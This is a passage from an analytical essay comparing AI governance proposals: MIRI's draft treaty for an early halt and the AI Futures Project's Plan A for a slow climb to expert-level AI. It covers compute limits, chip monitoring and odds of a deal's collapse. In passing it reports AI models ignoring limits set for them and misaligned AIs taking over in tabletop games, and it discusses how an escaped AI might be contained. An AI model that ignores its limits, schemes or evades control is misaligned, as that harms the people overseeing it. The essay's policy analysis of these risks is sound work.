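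Alexander answered that he had been misread. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he writes that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. This narrows the disagreement about what would be best, but a pause among companies would still be limited to the same few months or weeks.

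### What recent pauses and proposals would buy

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about how long a company could stop, because OpenAI was dealing with particular failures. After the September pause, training resumed without a live internet connection. Nobody at OpenAI had proposed waiting until alignment was solved.

A pause can delay progress by less than its own length, because staff and chips can move to whatever work is still allowed. OpenAI halted some kinds of training while other work continued, and when it restricted work on Astra, most of the computing power moved to permitted work.

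The AI Futures Project has modelled the same effect for Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and top-expert-level AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

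The delay is short partly because the company's people and older models keep doing research during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given. A pause that left the rest of the research untouched would do even less. By the project's estimate, starting a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although Lifland suspects the estimate is a little low.

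Amodei has promised that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If companies kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and four weeks for top-expert-level AI. Häggström had likened Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car in fog from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and now thinks 85 would have been closer. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI. Even if the wait for each generation stopped all progress, the six waits would add only twelve weeks.

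Amodei could fairly reply that he never offered the waiting period as time to solve alignment. It gives people a chance to examine each model before that model shapes the next one, and under his proposal a government agency could extend the period substantially. Lifland welcomes the 14-day trial partly as practice. But a rule that delays top-expert-level AI by a few months can't replace a five-year pause, and someone who thinks alignment needs years will have to rely on a treaty.

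### Whether an early halt would fail first

Moderates reply that an early halt would have to last longer, because researchers would have less capable AI to help them, and that a longer agreement is more likely to break down before the work is finished.

Lifland estimates a risk of roughly 35 to 40% that a deal will decline within five years, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. About half of that is the risk that the deal dissolves, and the other half is the risk that it survives but loses much of its effect. If the risk is the same in every five-year period, the chance that a deal is still intact after *t* years is 0.60 to 0.65 raised to the power *t*/5. The table also shows the chance that the deal has not dissolved, assuming that dissolution makes up half of the risk in each period.

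| Years since the deal began | Still intact | Not dissolved, though perhaps impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% | 80–83% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 64–68% |
| 16.5 | 19–24% | 48–53% |
| 25 | 8–12% | 33–38% |

The row for 16.5 years matches the earlier example of 15 years of serial research with no speed-up from AI. With serial steps four times as fast, that research would take 5.3 years, and the deal would have about a 60% chance of lasting that long. On these numbers, help from AI roughly triples the chance of finishing under an intact deal. Plan A doesn't get the full benefit, because its deal must also hold while AI slowly advances to top-expert level. The plan allows about ten years from signing to superintelligence, and the deal has a 36 to 42% chance of lasting that long.

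All of this assumes that the risk is constant. The risk could fall over time as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the rules. It could also rise if new leaders regret what their predecessors signed or if better algorithms make cheating easier. Impairment is also hard to interpret. A weakened deal might still slow everyone down somewhat, or it might restrain only the countries that obey it while the others race ahead.

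Pessimists answer that an early halt would carry a lower risk each year. A ban on training new AI until experts broadly agree that it is safe is simple, and officials can fairly easily tell when someone breaks it. Under Plan A, officials would have to keep making fine judgements about which systems are safe enough to build, while companies pressed them to approve the next one. A limit well below human level might also be easier to agree on, because it is a natural place to stop. A government that has already allowed several dangerous steps will find it hard to explain why it refuses the next.

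Supporters of a pause sometimes cite human cloning as a technology that the world has held back, and nuclear power as a partial example. Neither is a close match for AI. Nobody could have made as much money from cloning people as companies hope to make from AI, and several countries kept building nuclear plants while others stopped. These cases show that a restriction can outlast the governments that introduced it, but they are little help in predicting whether one would last when its members must give up so much.

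Going by the table, suppose an early halt must last 16.5 years and a late pause only 5.3. For the two to have the same chance of success, the early halt's yearly risk of failure would have to be about a third of the late pause's. To match Plan A, which lasts ten years, it would have to be three-fifths of Plan A's. Lifland guesses that the risk would be higher under Plan S, because weaker AI would be less useful for developing technologies that stabilise the deal. He grants that the first stage of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong.

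The time left after a deal breaks down also matters. Suppose a deal fails after three years. Lifland points out that by then Plan A would have yielded a lot of useful alignment research from improved AIs, and Plan S much less. But under Plan S, developers would also be further from superintelligence. If they still needed three years to reach it, alignment researchers would have three more years to work, with AI improving all the while. A late pause that failed at top-expert level might leave them a week, if Forethought is right about the dry tinder. The extra time after an early halt would shrink if companies had kept stockpiling chips and algorithms, which is why MIRI's draft restricts both.

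If two deals last equally long, the early halt gives researchers more calendar time, while the late pause gives them more help from AI. Someone who agrees with Soares that AI can't supply the missing ideas will prefer the early halt. Lifland prefers the late pause, largely because he expects deals to fail. If the risk of decline were very low, he would rate the two plans about equal, with Plan S possibly ahead. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangers while the world waited.

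## How far below human level the line would sit

An early halt would leave researchers with weaker AI than a late pause would, and how much weaker depends on where the line is set. MIRI's draft agreement sets numerical limits on the computing that goes into a model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they chose computing because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

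### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the runs use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Officials could make exceptions for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

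Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft gives governments 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Assuming optimistic but realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do small runs easily, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

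People could keep using existing models on monitored chips. They could also train those models further, up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of many capable models, so governments can't stop people from running them. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large improvements to these models.

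### Why the limits are so low

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none could do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. METR found that even the best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour.

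Governments have set limits below what already exists before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. But those governments knew what a battleship could do, whereas nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore err on the low side. A limit that is too low deprives people of some benefits until officials raise it, but officials may not get a chance to lower one that is too high.

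The draft's stated aim is to stop AI development before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research. Such an AI could find better algorithms, which would make up for the chips the agreement takes away. It would also be dangerous to run, not only to train, so inspectors would have to monitor how people used it. That is much more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new model.

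Some plans milder than the draft would monitor only newly made chips, on the theory that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also call relying on AI to do the alignment research "an irresponsible gamble". They want an agreement that could last for decades, though governments could end the halt sooner if alignment turned out to be easy.

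This reasoning supports a low limit better than it supports any particular figure. The limit of 10^24 is an acknowledged best guess, and the draft lets officials change it. If they see an urgent risk, the head of the agreement's technical body can change it immediately for 30 days.

### Why the draft restricts research too

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on computing permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have needed 10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP at the start.

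The next table shows what this would do to the draft's limit if nobody restricted research.

| Years of progress | What a 10^24 run is worth in the original methods | FLOP needed to match the original limit | Time this takes on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^22 | 9 days |
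| 5 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, anyone with 16 chips could match the original limit in a week, without needing approval. At the same rate, about 15 months of progress would bring a model like DeepSeek-R1 inside the 10^24 limit. If AI help doubled the pace of progress, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it might, the four years would shrink to about two.

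Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If the computing needed fell steadily, officials would have time to lower the limits, but a jump like that might give them no warning. And an approach other than today's large neural networks might need so little computing that the limits wouldn't restrict it.

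So the draft restricts research on better training methods for general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical.

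They say they dislike restricting research, but their argument for it is hard to refute. Anyone who wants a computing limit to hold for 20 years has to either slow the discovery of better algorithms or keep lowering the limit until it covers home computers. Their argument is weaker where it relies on the number of human researchers, which matters less as AI takes over more of the research.

### Whether the line still lies ahead

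Developers had trained models above the draft's FLOP limit before MIRI proposed it. But since the draft leaves existing models in use, the practical ceiling would be the best model available when the agreement took effect. The longest time horizon that METR measured grew more than twentyfold between March 2025 and November 2026, so a treaty signed now would freeze AI at a far higher level than one signed when the draft came out.

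Whether that level is still well below human level depends on the skill. On programming tasks that a computer can check, public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are still far behind people at designing evaluations. Someone who defines human-level AI as able to do most intellectual work can therefore reasonably say that the line has not been crossed. But this offers little reassurance, because the objection to a late pause is mainly about two skills, escaping control and doing AI research.

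The attacks of summer 2026 showed that models are no longer well below human level in hacking, which is a large part of escaping. It is less clear whether they are still well below it in AI research. At OpenAI, agents finish many short research tasks alone, but people still do most of the planning. AI speeds up AI research considerably but doesn't yet automate it, so the world could still meet the draft's stated aim. But at the rate METR measured, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, so there may not be many years left to meet it.

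A more immediate problem is that the draft bans training but lets people run existing models. This works only if running them can't do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues thought this was roughly true in August 2025, when existing AIs did not "obviously seem capable enough". It no longer looks true, given how much AI already seems to speed up research at Anthropic. Under the ban, a company could still use its models to search for better algorithms and hide the results until the agreement broke down.

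A halt in December 2026 would therefore also need some limits on use. One option MIRI's researchers have listed is to train models to refuse such research, which is technically easy. But anyone who has a model's weights can often train the refusal away, and the models that attacked real companies had also ignored limits set for them. Inspectors would probably have to monitor what the largest data centres were running, which MIRI had hoped to avoid.

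Negotiations could raise the ceiling further. Scher and colleagues outline six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and both countries would begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways of inspecting data centres, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. In the last two stages they would solve the remaining problems and then build superintelligence safely.

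Arms control has often grown in steps like these, and governments could take the first ones without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. But if each of the first three stages took a year and the trend held, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold before the ban began. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the agreement on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Scher and colleagues call their stages a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend them either. Lifland wants an immediate pause before negotiations begin, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and this may be the best compromise.

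### If leaders act only at the last minute

Governments may do very little until AI is highly advanced and has caused serious harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a plan for that case, called "Last-minute Wake-up". Governments would deal with the emergency first and then bring AI chips around the world under control. If they couldn't yet tell safe work from dangerous work, they might have to switch the chips off completely.

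By then, limits on new training might not be enough. If existing models were dangerous, governments would also have to restrict who could run them or train them further. They would ban research on better algorithms and stop companies from releasing their most capable models. The plan is meant to leave home computers alone, but that would be possible only if dangerous models had not spread and still needed many chips.

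An AI that had already escaped would be much harder to deal with. Investigators might trace it through its internet address. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites might check that their customers were human, to keep the AI from getting money and computers. If it were running only in data centres, people could shut those down. If it had spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest research on shutting off parts of the electrical grid or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. They don't know whether any of this would work.

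The plan is useful mainly because it shows the disadvantages of waiting. It shares many tools with the 2025 draft, but in an emergency governments would have to use them more harshly and in a hurry. Some of the tools didn't exist in 2025. According to the draft, there weren't even working prototypes for verifying a chip's location through its own hardware or for monitoring consumer computers.

Moderates don't have to accept this picture of a late pause. Governments that had spent several years tracking chips and training inspectors could stop late without cutting anybody's electricity. But they would need to do that work now, which both camps want.

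### Other ways to draw the line

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposes computing limits. As Barnett and colleagues summarise the plan, he wants to prevent only AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general. Mechanisms built into chips would enforce the limits, and developers would face greater legal liability for systems that combined the three properties. The plan would allow, for example, a highly capable system that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

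This fits AI's uneven abilities better than a single scale from subhuman to superhuman, because a system can be far above human level at one thing without being dangerous. But the most useful AI products of 2026 are agents that work alone on all kinds of tasks, so they already have two of the three properties, and developers would be under constant pressure to add the third. The plan also depends on chip mechanisms that had no working prototype in 2025.

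Governments could also halt production of new AI chips instead of restricting models. Barnett and colleagues think rival countries could easily verify a halt, because chip factories are few, large and fragile. If the chips needed for dangerous AI don't exist yet, a halt might delay it by decades even without a ban on research. They say the value of a halt depends on how soon it starts. It had a better chance when they proposed it in July 2025 than it has after another year and a half of building data centres.

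OpenAI would put the line above human level instead. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested gauging ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

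Suppose a model reads a passage and gives each word that actually comes next a probability *p*. Its perplexity is then

exp(−average of ln *p*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Unlike FLOP, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, so a limit on it wouldn't loosen each year the way the table shows a FLOP limit would. Developers can also often forecast it from smaller training runs, which partly answers MIRI's complaint that nobody can predict what a new model will be like.

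Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last criticism is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. More reinforcement learning could also make alignment worse, if Kokotajlo is right that companies already teach models to cheat through it.

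MIRI's draft avoids that loophole by counting reinforcement learning toward the FLOP limits. A treaty could require models to stay under limits on both measures. The larger disagreement would remain, since OpenAI's limits would begin somewhere above human ability and Scher and colleagues want to stop before reaching it. For pessimists, measuring progress better doesn't help if companies still advance past the point of danger.

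### What an early halt would cost

During the halt, the world would lose the benefits that more capable AI could have brought. The draft's exceptions would preserve some of them, since companies could still build narrow systems for medicine or driving, but not the largest ones people hope for, such as cures for most diseases from a general AI scientist.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a 16.5-year halt would result in about a billion deaths, or 12% of the people now alive. In that case, someone who cares only about people alive today should support the halt only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 12 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts future generations, or who doubts that superintelligence would save so many people so soon.

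MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, so for them a halt is easy to justify if it would lower that chance substantially. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But that comparison leaves out the possible benefits of AI. People might accept a larger risk from a technology that offered them a chance to escape disease, which a nuclear plant doesn't.

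The draft also has political drawbacks. It would take away the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to foreign inspectors and hurt AI companies and their investors. As a last resort, it allows countries to sabotage or bomb data centres that are trying to build superintelligence. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A verified agreement that included China would remove much of that danger, but a halt by the United States alone would increase it.

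Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people might control an aligned superintelligence. Their reply is weaker if superintelligence is still decades away, because people would then live under the monitoring for a long time to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

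### Whether it would ever end

Some people fear that a halt would become permanent. The LessWrong author wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, AI progress depends on investment and on steadily improving chips. A pause would probably end the momentum that attracts investors and cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips alone, and MIRI's draft would restrict research on that too.

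Katja Grace, who has argued for slowing AI, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She thinks people with this fear treat today's society as much more capable of acting than any future one, though she allows that she may be missing something.

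Her view has some historical support. Investment in AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. Under MIRI's draft, companies would also keep selling access to existing models, so the industry would not have to restart from nothing.

A country that wants to restart may not be able to, though. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto changes to the rules, so either could keep the halt going after the other wanted to end it. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and the others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead has a council of 15 countries decide most questions by majority. One government would then have less power to keep the halt going, but there would be more risk of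 a majority carelessly voting to end it.

The draft also doesn't require proof that an AI system is safe, which some critics think no system will ever provide. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

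The agreement about methods would be the hardest condition to meet. Researchers would have studied only models from before the halt, and methods that work on those might not work on much more capable models. The monitored project would probably have to build stronger systems gradually and check the methods on each one. At some point it would pass through human level, with the same danger of scheming that makes pessimists reject a late pause. Having decades of extra research and no competitors would be a real improvement, but an early halt would only postpone that step.

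Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. If biotechnology could produce researchers much smarter than today's best, they might find the ideas that alignment is missing. They would also start out with human feelings and values, which nobody knows how to give an AI. These researchers would speed up the serial steps of the research without relying on an AI that might be scheming.

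Enhancing human intelligence would be slow, however. With embryo selection or editing, more than 20 years would pass before the first of these people could begin research. Raising the intelligence of adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to raise it nearly enough. Some of the enhanced people might also prefer to work on making AI more capable. An early halt that relied on them would have to last a generation or more, and Lifland estimates that an agreement has only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving intact for 25 years.

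## The moderate plan to climb slowly and stop at top-expert level

The AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement will last for generations, so it designed Plan A to finish in about ten years. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that superintelligence should arrive over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of in a single year. Nobody has published a more detailed case for a late pause.

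### How the deal would work

Kokotajlo summarized the plan for 80,000 Hours. Governments would buy time by banning runaway automated AI research. They would make companies publish how they train their models, which would help other companies and countries catch up. They would also make sure that most of the progress made under the deal could be undone if the deal failed.

None of this works unless each government knows where the other's chips are. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend closely on one of the two. The two governments could tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors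 to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors could enter. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, but the project thinks engineers could finish it in one to two years. It would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The two governments would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. Today's companies would still train and sell models, and people everywhere could use them. Most of the improvement would come from larger training runs, with governments discouraging new kinds of algorithm. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the risk of misalignment comes from changes in how AIs are designed, and therefore that a bigger version of a familiar model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. More chips would also let companies use safe but inefficient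 methods. If a model that reasons in readable text needed ten times the computing power of an opaque one, a growing supply of chips would provide the extra computing power within a year or two.

Companies would have to publish nearly everything that happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the auditors, so he argued for this against co-authors who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He thinks it is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

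Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, while the other governments watched, complained, bargained and threatened. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials distrusted each other but stayed in constant contact about how to fight the war. The ceiling would depend on continuing negotiation, whereas MIRI's draft starts from fixed numbers.

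If the deal collapsed, both sides would be able to destroy the chips built since it began. Each might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could disable the other's without attacking its home territory. This is meant to deal with the "dry tinder" that worries Forethought, but it may be the hardest part to win support for. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt, who finds the technology roughly plausible, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there. Kokotajlo thinks the arrangement could fall through because governments disagree about who gets to destroy what.

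### The schedule and the conditions for going on

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the two countries reach their deal in 2029. AI development stops for about six months while inspectors set up their equipment. It then climbs to top-expert level over about five years and stops again.

Life would still change quickly during the climb. In the scenario, economic output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries then agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a "citizen's dividend" paid out of the new wealth. The authors think countries are more likely to stay in a deal that makes them rich. Many critics find these projections far too optimistic, and Mowshowitz partly agrees, but he thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

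From the mid-2030s, top-expert-level AIs would work on alignment under containment. This stage lasts about five years in the scenario and about ten in Alexander's summary. Moving on requires very high confidence that the AIs are aligned, so neither figure is a deadline.

Once people had that confidence, they would give AIs the final say over a few of the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while human governments went on making policy. This is meant to let trustworthy AIs prevent the wars and broken agreements that make waiting dangerous. Building superintelligence would require even stronger evidence. Alexander says that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. He says superintelligence follows soon after the handover in the scenario mostly to keep the story moving. Richard Ngo, who was paid to critique the drafts, wants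 a slower handover than the scenario shows, and Mowshowitz says its authors do too.

The plan is much vaguer about who decides that confidence is high enough. Without a world regulator, each government judges for itself, and a government that thought its rival was about to build something dangerous could threaten to destroy the chips. But carrying out the threat would wreck an economy that by then ran on AI. Kokotajlo discussed a case in which the United States decides the threat is empty, builds superintelligence, and turns out to have relied on a mistaken safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to build or use). He still thinks this would be a big improvement on the present course, because people would have had several years to study the problem and criticise one another's arguments. He is probably right, but those extra years would offer much weaker protection than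 a veto.

### The authors' odds

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. 80,000 Hours reports that they give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the scenario, reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15%. Even if governments did adopt the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combining his figure with the 5 to 20% range gives a 4 to 17% chance that something like the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

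The same critique reports another of the project's estimates, a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. This is lower than the 58 to 64% that follows from Lifland's five-year estimate if the risk stays constant. The two estimates are consistent if the risk falls over time. A deal that avoided both outcomes for five years would then have only about a 13 to 20% chance of either in the next five.

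It is harder to reconcile the 48% with Kokotajlo's 15%. If 48% of deals decline and 15% end in catastrophe, then at most about three in ten declining deals end in catastrophe, even if every deal that holds ends well. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present racing conditions. Either he expects a failed deal to leave the world much safer than it is now, or his 15% applies mostly to cases in which the deal holds. In the second case, the risk of attempting Plan A is well above 15%.

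Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous AI. This could happen at any time, but he worries most about the early years, when regulators have had little practice. The next most likely way is that the deal breaks down, perhaps over something that has little to do with AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

The project has also tested its ideas in about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. In roughly two of the ten, though, the players tightly limited computing power without finding out what companies used it for. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't do much alignment research, so several years later the world was hardly better prepared.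 Then a new American administration dropped the limits, AI quickly advanced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, people solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

Moderates fear that an early halt would lead to the first of these outcomes. But it occurred only about twice, in games organised by the plan's designers, and the person playing each AI decided whether it was misaligned. The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan might fail, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would.

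### Why the authors would rather keep climbing

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because a deal may fail early, and he wants some research help from improving AIs before it does. Alexander supports the worry about short-lived deals with two arms control examples. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before expiring in 2026. But an AI halt that lasted as long as the START treaties would cover even the 25-year serial steps in Soares's toy model, which is encouraging for pessimists.

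Secret programs give moderates another reason to keep improving AI. If the open programs stopped advancing, a hidden one with even a small number of chips might eventually overtake them. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of the open programs to keep them ahead. Alexander says the project calculates that a country using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

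That figure counts against a halt of several decades, which MIRI wants to make possible, but much less against a short one. The version of Plan S that Lifland likes best would stop capabilities for at least three to five years and then let them rise more slowly than Plan A does. Plan A's openness also helps cheats. Kokotajlo accepts that a hidden project would probably take much of its progress from the open ones, so governments couldn't stay ahead of it just by going faster. Under MIRI's draft, which restricts research as well as training, a hidden project would have less to copy.

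Better hardware also makes a halt harder to maintain, because it brings closer the day when home computers can run dangerous AI. Governments could easily slow this somewhat, but Alexander thinks stopping it completely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. He would rather finish the research before home computers can run dangerous AI.

A long halt might also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving for years during the halt, so the first developer to restart could pass through human level very quickly, before alignment researchers had seen any of the stages in between. Plan A spreads the same climb over years, which gives people time to study each stage.

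How serious this problem is depends on what the halt covers. The AI Futures Project's sketch of Plan S lets chip factories keep growing slowly under regulation. A reader called this a mistake and suggested cutting production and banning research into better chips. Hidden chips would wear out or be found over the years, and the world could restart with less computing power than it has now. That would limit the speed of any later race more reliably than Plan A's promise to destroy chips, because nobody would have to carry out a threat during a crisis. MIRI's draft already restricts research on AI chips, so the fear of a jump applies more to the AI Futures Project's version of Plan S than to MIRI's.

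Some moderates would change Plan A for the same reason. In the launch discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an employee of Lightcone, whose staff worked on it for months, suggested limiting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. The employee thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Tom Davidson of Forethought has a similar idea, which Kokotajlo called very reasonable. If such a deal collapsed, a country that wanted to race would still have to manufacture the chips, which takes a long time. Under Plan A, the chips would already exist unless somebody had destroyed them. Kokotajlo still prefers his own version because governments couldn't undo the invention of an algorithm that turned out to be dangerous.

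### What supporters of a halt reply

Critics doubt that officials could keep making the safety judgements that Plan A requires. Nobody yet knows how to write rules that reliably tell a good safety case from a bad one, and the rules would have to work for many companies over many years. Kokotajlo himself thinks the plan is most likely to fail through a wrong approval, which supports the critics' concern. A commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* adds that Plan A is far more complex than Plan S and has more points of failure, and thinks recent political momentum favours a halt.

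Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks the plan would still do a fair amount of good if governments carried it out badly or only in part. He says its core is verification and very strong transparency, which would help a lot on their own. The tabletop exercises fit this view, since the players whose limits on computing power failed had left out the transparency. But Kokotajlo considers transparency the least likely part to happen, so governments may well adopt some other part of the plan instead.

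Plan A also gives up the natural stopping point that a ban on new training provides, and each step past that point brings AI closer to the level at which a broken deal would be most dangerous. Some supporters of a halt want several years for companies to lose their momentum and learn to treat training any new AI as dangerous. They doubt that the six-month stop at the start of Plan A would change anyone's habits. They would view the plan more favorably if the American government became much less corrupt after the 2028 election, or if AI tools clearly began to improve public debate.

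A halt also need not end in a sudden jump, because a government able to choose a slow climb now could choose one after the halt. The international body that Scher and colleagues propose could raise the limits in small steps, as Plan A would.

Moderates can fairly respond that this body would then be running something very like Plan A, with the same difficult judgements to make. A halt would also have slowed the practical work of making present kinds of AI safer, so officials might face the same decisions with less evidence. But regulators would have had years to build institutions before any decision could be fatal, which ought to help with the early mistakes that worry Kokotajlo most. Lifland accepts that the extra time and the slower climb should reduce this risk.

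A government that chose a slow climb after 30 years would also need its rivals to choose the same, and its rivals might have changed by then. This is a stronger objection than the fear of a jump, because a government can't protect itself from its rivals' choices just by being careful. The objection's strength depends mainly on how long a deal would last. Mowshowitz notes that Raymond Arnold, who also works at Lightcone, also considers the length of a deal important for choosing among versions of both plans.

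Nobody knows which plan would be easier to achieve. Supporters of a halt say that a government that had set up all of Plan A's inspections could shut down development with only two or three more steps. A halt would also appeal to the many people who dislike AI, whereas Plan A would take away most of their jobs. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A is more feasible and more stable, but he isn't confident. He has asked people in Washington, and thinks they understand what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible once AI has changed things.

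### Where the camps meet

When a critic in the launch discussion asked for a blanket ban on new models, one of the scenario's authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo said that if he became convinced that governments could make stable deals lasting decades, this would be a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S. His preference for Plan A therefore depends a good deal on a forecast about governments, and new evidence about treaties could change it even if he learned nothing new about AI.

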